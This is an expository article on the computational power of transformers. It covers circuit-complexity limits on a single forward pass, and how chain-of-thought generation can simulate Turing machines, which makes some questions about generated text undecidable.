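# Turing completeness of chain-of-thought transformers and the undecidability of what they generate

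## Token-by-token generation, Turing machines and undecidable questions

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and returns a score for every token that could come next. If it has to answer after a single such calculation, it can solve only a limited range of problems. Most current models use chain of thought: they generate intermediate tokens and read them back before they answer. Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, chain of thought makes a transformer Turing complete, meaning it can compute every function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute.

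For some simple questions about Turing machines, such as whether a given machine will ever stop, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If text generation can do whatever a Turing machine does, some questions about generated text should be just as hard. To see which ones, it helps to define exactly how a model generates text and to know what can be proved about Turing machines.

### The generation loop

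A forward pass is one run of the transformer's layers over the current token sequence. Training is over by this point, so the layers and their weights are the same in every pass. Each pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate rule uses the scores to pick a token. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token, while sampling converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward computation is deterministic, so any randomness comes from the choice of token.

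The system then appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Write F(w) for the token that the model and a deterministic picking rule produce after the text w, and a dot for joining texts together. Generation is then

w₀ = w, wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · F(wᵢ).

Everything the model has generated so far is part of its next input. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next. Real systems store some intermediate results to save time, but could recompute them from the text.

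Kolaitis and Sengupta fix the number of generation steps in advance as a function of input length, which is convenient for comparing models with circuits. In chat systems, the vocabulary contains a stop token, and the loop ends when the picking rule selects it. Otherwise, the loop ends only at an outside limit, which is either a cap the operator sets on output length or the context window, the number of tokens the model can read in one pass. Without these limits, the loop may never end. For example, a model that always gives the highest probability to "B" after "A" and to "A" after "B" will alternate forever under greedy decoding.

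Attention is the part of the transformer that lets a token late in the text depend on one much earlier. At each position, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores every position j up to and including i by taking the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, then dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer returns the average of the values under those weights. If three positions score 4, 1 and 1, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so the result is mostly the value at the first position. Doubling the scores raises the first position's weight to over 99 per cent. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which reads only the highest-scoring position or positions.

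### Turing machines

Turing (1936) introduced these machines in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He modeled them on a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can keep only so much in mind at once but can always write things down. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a finite number of states, which correspond to what the person has in mind. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a finite table of rules determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

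De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives a machine with four working states that adds two numbers. The machine represents each number n as a row of n + 1 ones, with a single 0 between the two numbers.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | no rule | write 0, move right, go to q2 |
| q2 | write 1, move left, go to q3 | write 1, move right, stay in q2 |
| q3 | write 0, move right, go to q4 | write 1, move left, stay in q3 |
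| q4 | no rule | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts on the leftmost 1 of 11011. It erases that 1, moves right to the gap, fills it with a 1, then moves back and erases one more 1. After six steps it halts with 00111 on the tape, where the three ones stand for 2.

Other machines never halt, some by design. Turing's first example prints alternating 0s and 1s forever.

Unlike a real computer, a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. De Mol notes that these assumptions keep the definition of "computable" from being too narrow, since no function is excluded just for lack of memory. They also make negative results strong, because if a machine with unlimited tape can't do something, a computer with finite memory can't do it either. Going from "no Turing machine can" to "no algorithm can" requires the Church–Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can carry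 out any procedure that anyone would recognise as mechanical. The thesis has no strict proof, because it links a formal notion to an informal one, but nobody has found a counterexample, and rival definitions of computability have turned out equivalent to Turing's.

A greedy language model somewhat resembles a Turing machine. Its weights are finite and fixed, like the rule table, and its text can grow, like the used part of the tape. But unlike a Turing machine, which can go back and overwrite symbols, the model can only add to the end of its text.

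### One machine that runs all the others

A rule table is finite, so one can write it as text. Turing wrote the i-th state as a D followed by i A's and the j-th symbol as a D followed by j C's, and separated the rules with semicolons. Replacing each letter or semicolon with a digit then encodes the machine as a single integer. One machine can therefore take another machine's description as its input.

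The universal machine is a single fixed machine that can simulate any machine T from a description of T. Its tape holds T's rules, followed by a record of T's run: what is on T's tape, where the head is and which state T is in. The universal machine compares the latest entry in the record with the rules until it finds the one that applies, then writes the next entry at the end. Apart from some temporary marks, it leaves the earlier entries unchanged. Turing's construction therefore simulates a machine that overwrites its tape by adding entries to a growing record, which suggests that generated text might be used in the same way.

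### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A yes-or-no question about an infinite family of cases is decidable if one algorithm always finishes and answers correctly for every case. For example, "Is this number prime?" is decidable. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm correctly answers yes in every case where the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no.

Halting is semi-decidable, because one can simply run the machine and wait. If it halts, the finished run is a finite piece of evidence that anyone can check. If it doesn't halt, the claim covers infinitely many steps and, as Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, put the point, there is nothing finite to exhibit. (Σ1 is the logicians' label for semi-decidable questions, and Π1 is the label for their negations.)

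A question is decidable if one algorithm can confirm its yes cases and another can confirm its no cases. Run the two in alternating steps, and one of them must eventually finish. Whether halting is decidable therefore depends on whether an algorithm can confirm that a machine runs for ever. This is easy when a machine's configuration (its state, head position and entire tape) repeats, because the machine is then in a loop it will never leave. It is harder when a machine runs for ever without repeating a configuration. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and then search ever larger numbers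 for ever, without repeating a configuration.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

The usual proof assumes that a perfect halting checker exists and uses it to build a program that the checker gets wrong.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program p together with any input x. H always finishes. It outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs for ever on x.
2. Use H to build another program, Q. Q takes the text of a program p as its input and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H outputs "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", Q halts at once.
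3. Q is a program like any other and has a text. Run Q on that text.
4. Inside this run, H has to output "yes" or "no" on the question whether Q halts on its own text. If it outputs "yes", Q loops for ever, so "yes" was wrong. If it outputs "no", Q halts, so "no" was wrong.

This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such H exists and the halting problem is undecidable. Since halting is semi-decidable, the previous argument shows that running for ever is not semi-decidable, so no algorithm can confirm every case of it.

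The proof does not depend on how H works internally. H could search for proofs or use a neural network trained on every program ever written. Kang and Kim prove a version of this for systems in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a strict checker tests them. A better model finds more of the answers that exist within a given budget, but it cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

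Undecidability, however, is a property of an infinite family of cases. For one machine on one input, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. The proof also does not rule out a checker that is right about a great many programs and reports that it cannot decide the rest.

A family of halting questions can be undecidable even if they are all about the same machine. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the halting problem for a single universal machine, where only the input varies, is equivalent to the full halting problem. A solver for that machine would solve halting for every machine, because the universal machine can simulate any other machine whose description is included in its input.

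### "Will it ever print this symbol?"

Turing's 1936 paper proved, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Textbooks regularly credit the paper with the halting theorem, but Hamkins and Nenu show that the theorem isn't there, at least not in that form. The word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and Turing designed his machines to go on printing digits forever. The familiar self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis.

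The printing problem fits generated text more naturally than the halting problem does, and the two are nearly the same. Someone with a method for deciding the printing problem could also find out whether a program halts. They would alter the program to print a special symbol, one it never otherwise uses, just before it halts, and then ask whether the altered program ever prints that symbol. Conversely, someone who could decide the halting problem could find out whether a program ever prints a given symbol by altering it to halt only when it prints that symbol, and then asking whether it halts.

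This kind of translation is called a reduction. If every case of problem A translates mechanically into a case of problem B with the same answer, and A is undecidable, then B is undecidable too, because a method for deciding B would also decide A. Nearly every undecidability result about neural networks is proved this way. The hard part is building a network that faithfully carries out the steps of an arbitrary machine.

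### An early case: recurrent networks

The first well-known construction of this kind for ordinary-looking neural networks came 25 years before the transformer. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, and that 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. Each neuron in these networks repeatedly computes a new value by taking a weighted sum of the previous values of all the neurons and clipping it to the range from 0 to 1.

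A network with a fixed number of neurons can store an unlimited tape in the digits of the neurons' values. A tape can be split at the head into two stacks, one for each side, and Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of binary symbols as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. If a stack has value q, clipping 4q − 2 to the range from 0 to 1 gives its top symbol. Removing a 1 from the top changes the value to 4q − 3, which in this example is 1/4, the code for a stack that holds a single 0. A neuron can do both operations because it computes a clipped weighted sum.

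They also concluded that whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0 is undecidable, because the halting problem reduces to this question.

A stack of n symbols takes 2n bits in a single neuron, so this computing power depends on numbers that can become more precise as the computation grows. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) also lists unbounded computation time among the assumptions and warns that the setting differs substantially from modern practice. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that simple recurrent networks with fixed-size numbers and a constant amount of work per symbol recognise only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. The same architecture can therefore be Turing complete or limited to regular languages, depending on what one assumes about its numbers and running time.

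A transformer that generates text can also use the text itself as memory, and the text grows with every step. The comparison with Turing machines therefore doesn't depend only on infinitely precise arithmetic, although precision still matters.

Under greedy decoding, many questions about a model's output are decidable. One forward pass gives the next token, and generating the first thousand tokens shows whether a certain word appears in them. The question of whether the word will ever appear, with no limit on length, looks exactly like Turing's printing problem. Whether it is as hard depends on whether generation can simulate an arbitrary Turing machine, and on what one has to assume about the model for that to be possible. If it can, we still need to determine which questions about its output are undecidable.

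## What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

A single forward pass cannot simulate an arbitrary Turing machine, because it always stops after a fixed number of layers, while a Turing machine may need any number of steps. A forward pass is also much more limited than this implies. It has nearly the same structure as a Boolean circuit, so results about circuits show which problems it can solve and which it probably can't.

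### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of gates with no loops. It takes a string of bits as input. Each gate computes a simple function of input bits or other gates' outputs, and one gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. If all the gates at one level work at the same time, the depth determines how long the circuit takes.

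A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. The families in this section all have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

AC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve at constant depth using AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. One example is adding two binary numbers (Chiang, 2024, *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*).

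TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Padding the inputs with constants turns a majority gate into a threshold gate, which tests whether at least k of its inputs are 1. A single majority gate decides whether most of n bits are 1, a problem that Kolaitis and Sengupta list as provably outside AC0. Threshold gates can also compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even. For each even k, one gate tests for at least k ones, another tests for at most k, and an AND gate combines the two. An OR gate then combines the results for all even k. This takes three levels of gates for any input length.

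NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of levels. One example is deciding whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. NC1 contains TC0. Theorists generally assume it also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved this.

These definitions allow the circuits for different input lengths to be completely unrelated. There is therefore a family whose n-th circuit stores whether the n-th Turing machine halts, which solves an undecidable problem with trivial circuits. To prevent this, theorists usually require a uniform family, in which a single algorithm with very little memory can write out the circuit for any given n, so that the family can solve only decidable problems.

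### Why a forward pass fits into TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0. Log precision means that, for an input of n tokens, every number inside the model has at most c · log₂ n bits, for some constant c. For a million-token input, log₂ n is about 20, so c = 2 would allow about 40 bits.

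A number of at most c log₂ n bits has at most nᶜ possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it from a lookup table. The circuit has one AND gate to recognise each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of the output. Including the NOT gates, it has depth 3 and polynomially many gates. The same method works for a function of two or three such numbers, but the number of gates grows as a larger power of n.

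Attention also has to add up n numbers, one from each position, and a lookup table for all of them together would be exponentially large. Merrill and Sabharwal use threshold gates for this step. They convert each floating-point number into a long integer, add the integers with a known constant-depth circuit, and round the total back to a short number. Write D for the depth of this adding circuit, which doesn't depend on n. One transformer layer then works as follows at each position i:

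1. Look up how strongly position i attends to each position j, before normalisation. The circuits for all j sit side by side, so the depth is 3.
2. Add up these n strengths, at depth D.
3. Divide each strength by the total and multiply it by the vector at position j, again by lookup, at depth 3.
4. Add up the n results, at depth D.
5. Apply the rest of the layer, which involves only position i, by lookup at depth 3.

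Each layer has a depth of 9 + 2D, and the circuits for all positions run in parallel. Turning the input tokens into vectors adds 3 levels, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + L(9 + 2D). A longer input makes this circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can construct the circuit, which makes the circuit family uniform.

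*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) recounts that the first TC0 bound applied only to attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. Assuming log precision made it possible to include softmax. Chiang has since shown that transformers stay within TC0 even if their precision grows as fast as any polynomial in n. Lookup tables no longer work at that precision, so he proves separately that TC0 circuits can carry out each arithmetic operation, including the exponentials in softmax. He concedes that nobody could compute with so many digits in practice, but the result means that the TC0 limit isn't just an effect of rounding.

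With less precision, the class gets smaller. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of bits stays constant as the input grows, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0. The same limit applies to transformers that attend to only one position at a time, even with arbitrary rational precision.

TC0 is also a reasonably close upper bound on what a pass can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that takes a description of any threshold circuit of depth d and an input to it, and computes the circuit's output.

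They suggest that the limit comes from processing all positions at once, which is also what makes transformers practical to train. Any equally parallel architecture might then have similar limits. They present this as speculation, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) gives it some support by proving the same TC0 bound for state-space models, whose design suggests that they carry a running state from token to token.

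### Following five objects through a list of swaps

Suppose that balls A, B, C, D and E are in positions 1 to 5, and a list says which two positions to swap at each step. If the list is (1 2), (2 3), (4 5), (1 3), the arrangement changes like this:

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → BCAED → ACBED

Ball E ends up in position 4. A program can solve this problem with very little memory, because it only needs to store which of the 120 possible arrangements is the current one. But it has to go through the swaps one after another.

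A circuit can save time by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel. Doing (1 2) and then (2 3) amounts to a single rearrangement of the five positions, and so does doing (4 5) and then (1 3). The circuit can compute both rearrangements at once and then combine them. Each round halves the length of the list, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. A small circuit of fixed size can combine two rearrangements, so the total depth for n swaps is proportional to log n and the problem is in NC1.

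Nobody knows how to compute, at constant depth, the final order of five objects after an arbitrarily long sequence of swaps. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. For example, swapping positions 2 and 3 and then positions 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into CABDE, while doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives BCADE. With up to four objects, one can break the rearrangements down into stages within which order doesn't matter, so that counting is enough, but no such breakdown exists for five.

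Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* explains that answering "where does ball 5 end up?" for every list of swaps requires solving an NC1-complete problem, meaning that a simple translation, which adds only constant depth, turns any case of any NC1 problem into a case of this one. For example, a formula like the one above translates into a list of rearrangements whose overall effect depends on whether the formula is true. If TC0 circuits could track five objects, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

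The same structure appears in less artificial tasks, such as following the moves in a chess game or the values of variables in a program. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) finds it in videos of shuffled objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses lists of rearrangements to study state tracking in general, because any other state-tracking problem in NC1 can be translated into a problem about rearrangements.

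So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length in a single pass. It may still handle short lists, since the result only implies that it fails on some sufficiently long ones. A weaker assumption, that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, rules out some other tasks. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* gives two examples, solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a grammar in the input generates a given string.

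Both assumptions are unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has ruled out the possibility that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve every polynomial-time problem. That would be surprising, but theorists have very few methods for proving that circuits can't do something. The problem is also hard to avoid by reasoning about transformers directly. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, noted that proving softmax transformers can't evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would settle a long-open question about circuits.

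### A limit that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on what transformers with several layers can compute, without assuming anything about circuit classes. The proof uses the fact that each position in a text-generating transformer can read only itself and earlier positions.

In their task, the input contains L lookup tables and ends with a query. The model has to look up an entry in one table, use the result and part of the query to find an entry in the next table, and so on. The tables appear in reverse order, so the last one used comes first in the input. The positions that hold a table therefore can't use the results of previous lookups to determine which of its entries matters.

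Let H be the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer), d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers fails at this task whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

The proof assigns each part of the input to a player who knows only that part. The players exchange messages in rounds, one for each layer, and the size of the messages depends on H · d · p. If the messages are too short, the last position has the same information after L rounds for some versions of the final table that require different answers.

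With L + 1 layers, however, a very small transformer can do the task. The theorem therefore shows that one extra layer can make a large difference, but it doesn't give a single task that is too hard for every fixed number of layers, so it leaves open whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

It also has little bearing on models of realistic size. For a two-layer transformer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, H · d · p is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, so the condition holds only for inputs of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The result matters mainly because it proves, without assuming any conjecture, that the number of layers can limit what a transformer computes.

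### What Hahn proved about parity

Hahn's paper proves different theorems for hard and softmax attention. These theorems are narrower than the claim people often cite the paper for, that transformers cannot compute parity.

For hard attention, in which each head reads a single position, Hahn proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads can recognise parity at all input lengths. He showed that one can fix a small share of the input bits, say 10 per cent, to values that draw the heads' attention, so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the input is. In a long enough input, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model gets one of the two cases wrong. The proof works for any weights and any activation function. It adapts a technique that circuit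 theorists used in the 1980s to show that parity is outside AC0.

Softmax attention gives every position some weight, and Hahn proved that changing one symbol other than the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the input length n. Changing one bit always reverses the parity, so on long inputs the model has to give nearly the same probabilities to inputs with opposite answers. As the input gets longer, the model's cross-entropy (the average penalty for giving a low probability to the correct answer) approaches that of guessing.

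The model could still be right every time. If it gave the correct answer a probability of 50.1 per cent at one length and 50.01 per cent at a greater one, its cross-entropy would be close to chance, but greedy decoding would always choose correctly because it picks the most probable answer. Hahn says he can't bound accuracy for softmax attention. His definition of a layer also leaves out layer normalisation, a step in most real transformers that rescales each vector and can enlarge small differences.

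The three-level circuit above shows that parity is in TC0, so the TC0 bound doesn't rule it out, and some fixed-depth transformers can compute it. According to Chiang, every regular language is either NC1-complete or in a class that averaging hard attention can handle, given suitable position encodings. Parity is in the second group, while tracking five objects is NC1-complete. Both tasks need only a small, fixed memory when done step by step, but parity reduces to counting and tracking five objects apparently doesn't.

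A transformer whose attention heads each read one position can't compute parity for every input length. Softmax transformers of the kind Hahn defines give the answer with less and less confidence as the input gets longer.

### Adding layers as the input grows

All these limits assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) relaxed this assumption in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times, and let the number of repetitions grow with log₂ n.

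This is enough to recognise every regular language, including one that encodes the five-object problem. Like the circuit that combines neighbouring swaps, the model works out the overall effect of stretches of text, and each repetition doubles the length of the stretches it has worked out.

A log-depth transformer can also decide whether a network has a path from one point to another. Once it has computed which pairs of points are connected by a path of at most 2ᵏ steps, it can find the pairs connected by a path of at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps by checking for a midpoint that joins two of these shorter paths. The construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a network of n points, or 262,144 tokens for 64 points.

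These results also imply that for any regular language, there is an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers, d, that recognizes it on inputs of up to about 2^((d−9)/4) tokens. That limit is about 55 tokens for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained small transformers on a version of the five-object problem, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. For each model size, they took the best of several training runs and measured how far into a sequence the model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Among models with 6 to 24 layers, doubling this length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. Making the model wider helped much less, with each doubling of the width adding only about seven tokens in six-layer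 models. The models were trained only for this task, so the numbers don't carry over directly to large language models, but the pattern matches the theory.

In theory, too, width is a poor substitute for depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even when its width grows polynomially in n. Even logarithmic depth probably isn't enough for problems such as solving systems of linear equations.

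Generating tokens before answering is another way to give the model more steps, but a transformer that generates a number of tokens proportional to log n is still limited to TC0. There are only polynomially many texts of that length, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel.

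## How generated tokens carry out the steps of a Turing machine

A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating one token for each step the machine takes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves this by constructing such a transformer for any given machine. Each token encodes the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves.

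The text is a list of changes to the tape, not the tape itself, so before each step the transformer has to compute from the list which symbol is under the head.

### One step, one token

Suppose the machine has a single tape that starts out blank. To generate the next token, the transformer does the following:

1. It recovers the head's position from the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1.
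2. It finds the latest token that wrote a symbol at that position.
3. It reads the symbol in that token. If no token has written there, the square is still blank.
4. It takes the current state from the last token, looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and outputs the new state, symbol and move as the next token.

Each layer's feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time, can store the machine's whole rule table, so looking up the rule is easy. Finding the symbol under the tape head is harder, because the head's position can become arbitrarily large and the token that contains the symbol can be arbitrarily far back.

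The same method works for machines with several tapes. Each token then contains a move for every tape and a symbol for every writable tape, and separate attention heads track the different tapes.

### A six-step example

The two-state busy beaver writes more 1s than any other two-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s and eventually halts. It has four rules:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
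|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The transformer begins with a start token that contains state A, a blank (here a 0) and no move. It then generates six more tokens, one for each step:

| Step | Head position | Latest token that wrote there | Symbol read | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
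| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | B, 1, right |
| 2 | 1 | none | 0 | A, 1, left |
| 3 | 0 | token 1 | 1 | B, 1, left |
| 4 | −1 | none | 0 | A, 1, left |
| 5 | −2 | none | 0 | B, 1, right |
| 6 | −1 | token 4 | 1 | halt, 1, right |

Before step 3, the head has moved right once and left once, so it is back at position 0. Token 1 wrote a 1 there. Token 2 contains the current state, A. The rule for state A and symbol 1 is to write 1, move left and go to state B, which gives token 3.

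The moves before step 6 are right, left, left, left, right, which add up to −1, so the head is at position −1. Only token 4 records a write there, and its symbol is 1. The machine is in state B and reads 1, so it writes 1, moves right and halts. The tape now has 1s at positions −2, −1, 0 and 1.

A token's symbol belongs to the square where the head was before that token's move. Merrill and Sabharwal's printed formula instead pairs the symbol with the position after the move. Taken literally, this would make the lookup at step 3 miss token 1 and return a blank. The mistake is easy to fix because the transformer can also compute the position before the move.

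If the machine has output, the transformer generates it after the halting token, one token per symbol. It finds each symbol with the same kind of lookup, going from square to square.

### Comparing positions with layer normalisation

Attention computes averages, so it can't add up the moves directly. If a head gives equal weight to m tokens whose moves add up to h, the result is h/m. This average changes as the text grows, even when the machine returns to the same position. The busy beaver is at position −1 before both step 4 and step 6, but the average move, including the start token, is −1/4 the first time and −1/6 the second.

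A second attention head can compute 1/m by averaging a value that is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else. The transformer could now recover h by dividing h/m by 1/m, but its layers have no division operation for arbitrary numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation instead, which subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales the result to a fixed length. They apply it to a vector whose mean is already zero:

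φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²).

Multiplying x and y by the same positive number doesn't change the result, because the number cancels. Therefore

φ(h/m, 1/m) = φ(h, 1),

which depends on the position h but not on the length of the text. In the example, φ(−1/4, 1/4) and φ(−1/6, 1/6) are both (−1, 1, 1, −1)/2. Merrill and Sabharwal call this vector the layer-norm hash of the position.

For two positions q and k, the dot product of the hashes is

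φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This is 1 if q = k and less than 1 otherwise, because (q² + 1)(k² + 1) exceeds (qk + 1)² by (q − k)². So if the query is the hash of the current position and each token's key is the hash of the position where it wrote, the tokens that wrote at the current position get the highest score.

At step 6, the current position is −1. The start token and tokens 1 and 3 belong to position 0 and score about 0.71. Token 2 records a write at position 1 and scores 0, while token 4 records a write at −1 and scores 1, so hard attention selects only token 4. Token 5 isn't considered because a token can't attend to itself in this construction. This doesn't affect the result, because the tape head has just moved away from the square written at step 5.

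### Finding the latest write

A machine can write on the same square many times, and only the latest symbol counts. At step 3, for example, the start token and token 1 both get a score of 1, since both belong to position 0. The start token contains a blank, so choosing it would give the wrong answer.

To choose the later token, the transformer subtracts a small penalty from each score, with smaller penalties for later tokens. The penalty must be small enough that a token from a neighbouring square never gets the highest score. This is difficult when the head is far from where it started, because the hashes of neighbouring positions are then almost identical. For positions 99 and 100, the dot product is only about 5 billionths below 1. In general, the dot product for positions i and i − 1 is at least 1/(2i⁴) below 1.

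The penalty therefore has to shrink about as fast as 1/j⁴ for the j-th token. An attention head can compute 1/j as an average, and other heads can compute 1/(j − 1), 1/(j − 2) and 1/(j − 3). Taking differences gives smaller numbers. For example, 1/(j − 1) − 1/j = 1/(j(j − 1)), and two more rounds of differences give

6 / (j(j − 1)(j − 2)(j − 3)).

Merrill and Sabharwal divide the penalty by 100 and use separate values for the first four positions. This keeps the penalty large enough to break ties but too small to make the transformer pick the wrong square.

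If no earlier token records a write at the current position, attention still returns a symbol, usually from a nearby square. The transformer therefore also retrieves the hash of that symbol's position, and treats the current square as blank if this hash differs from the hash of the current position. It reads the input similarly, by comparing the head's position on the input tape with the position of each input token.

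The number of bits needed to distinguish such small gaps grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, so log precision is enough. The construction also assumes hard attention and a layer normalisation that can be applied to selected parts of a vector. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that softmax attention would need weights that grow polynomially with the length of the text to separate such close scores. They give a different construction that keeps the scores well apart but needs more layers and wider vectors for longer runs. They also wrote a program that turns Turing machines into transformers of this kind and checked it on random machines.

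### What a given number of tokens makes possible

Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by generating t(n) tokens for an input of length n. The construction above uses one token per step, so every problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps is in CoT(t(n)).

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove two upper bounds by simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. For the first, a bound on time, the machine runs n + t(n) forward passes, each of which compares the current position with at most n + t(n) earlier ones. With log precision, this takes about n² + t(n)² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

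The second bound concerns memory. A single forward pass is in TC0, so a Turing machine can compute it using memory proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. If the machine stores the generated tokens and recomputes everything else, it needs memory proportional to t(n) + log n.

The results for different numbers of tokens are as follows:

| Tokens generated | What they are enough for | Upper limit |
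|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | All of TC0, if the vectors may grow polynomially with n | TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every problem a Turing machine solves in linear time | Roughly quadratic time, and memory proportional to n |
| Polynomial in n | Every problem in P | P |
| Unlimited | Every semi-decidable problem | Semi-decidable problems |

P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. The first three rows assume log precision. The constructions for the second and third rows use hard attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

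A transformer that generates logarithmically many tokens is still limited to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, may be looser. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such a transformer stays within AC0 if it uses a constant number of bits per number.

If the number of tokens it generates can grow linearly with the input, a transformer can track five balls through a list of swaps of any length, which it probably can't do in a single pass. After each swap, it generates a token for the current arrangement, so the next arrangement depends only on the last token and the next swap in the input. To find that swap, the transformer counts the arrangements it has generated and uses the layer-norm hash to match the count to an input position. The same method recognises any regular language, using n + 1 tokens for an input of length n.

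The upper bound suggests that linearly many tokens are not enough for some other familiar problems, such as recognising context-free languages, which can include nested structures like brackets inside brackets. If linearly many tokens were enough for every context-free language, there would be a roughly quadratic-time algorithm for recognising them, faster than any known algorithm.

With a quadratic number of tokens, a transformer can decide whether a directed network has a path from one point to another. An ordinary program can do this in linear time by following links, but a Turing machine may need quadratic time because its head has to travel along the tape. Merrill and Sabharwal don't rule out a transformer that uses fewer tokens.

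The two bounds match when the number of tokens is polynomial in the input length n. A machine that runs for n³ steps needs about n³ tokens, and simulating a transformer that generates n³ tokens takes about n⁶ steps, which is also polynomial. Transformers that generate polynomially many tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P, including systems of linear equations, which a single pass probably can't solve. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. A polynomial number of tokens can still be impractical, since for an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ is a billion, and each generated token needs its own forward pass.

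The construction builds a separate transformer for each Turing machine because each machine has its own rules. The theorem therefore doesn't provide one transformer that solves every problem in P.

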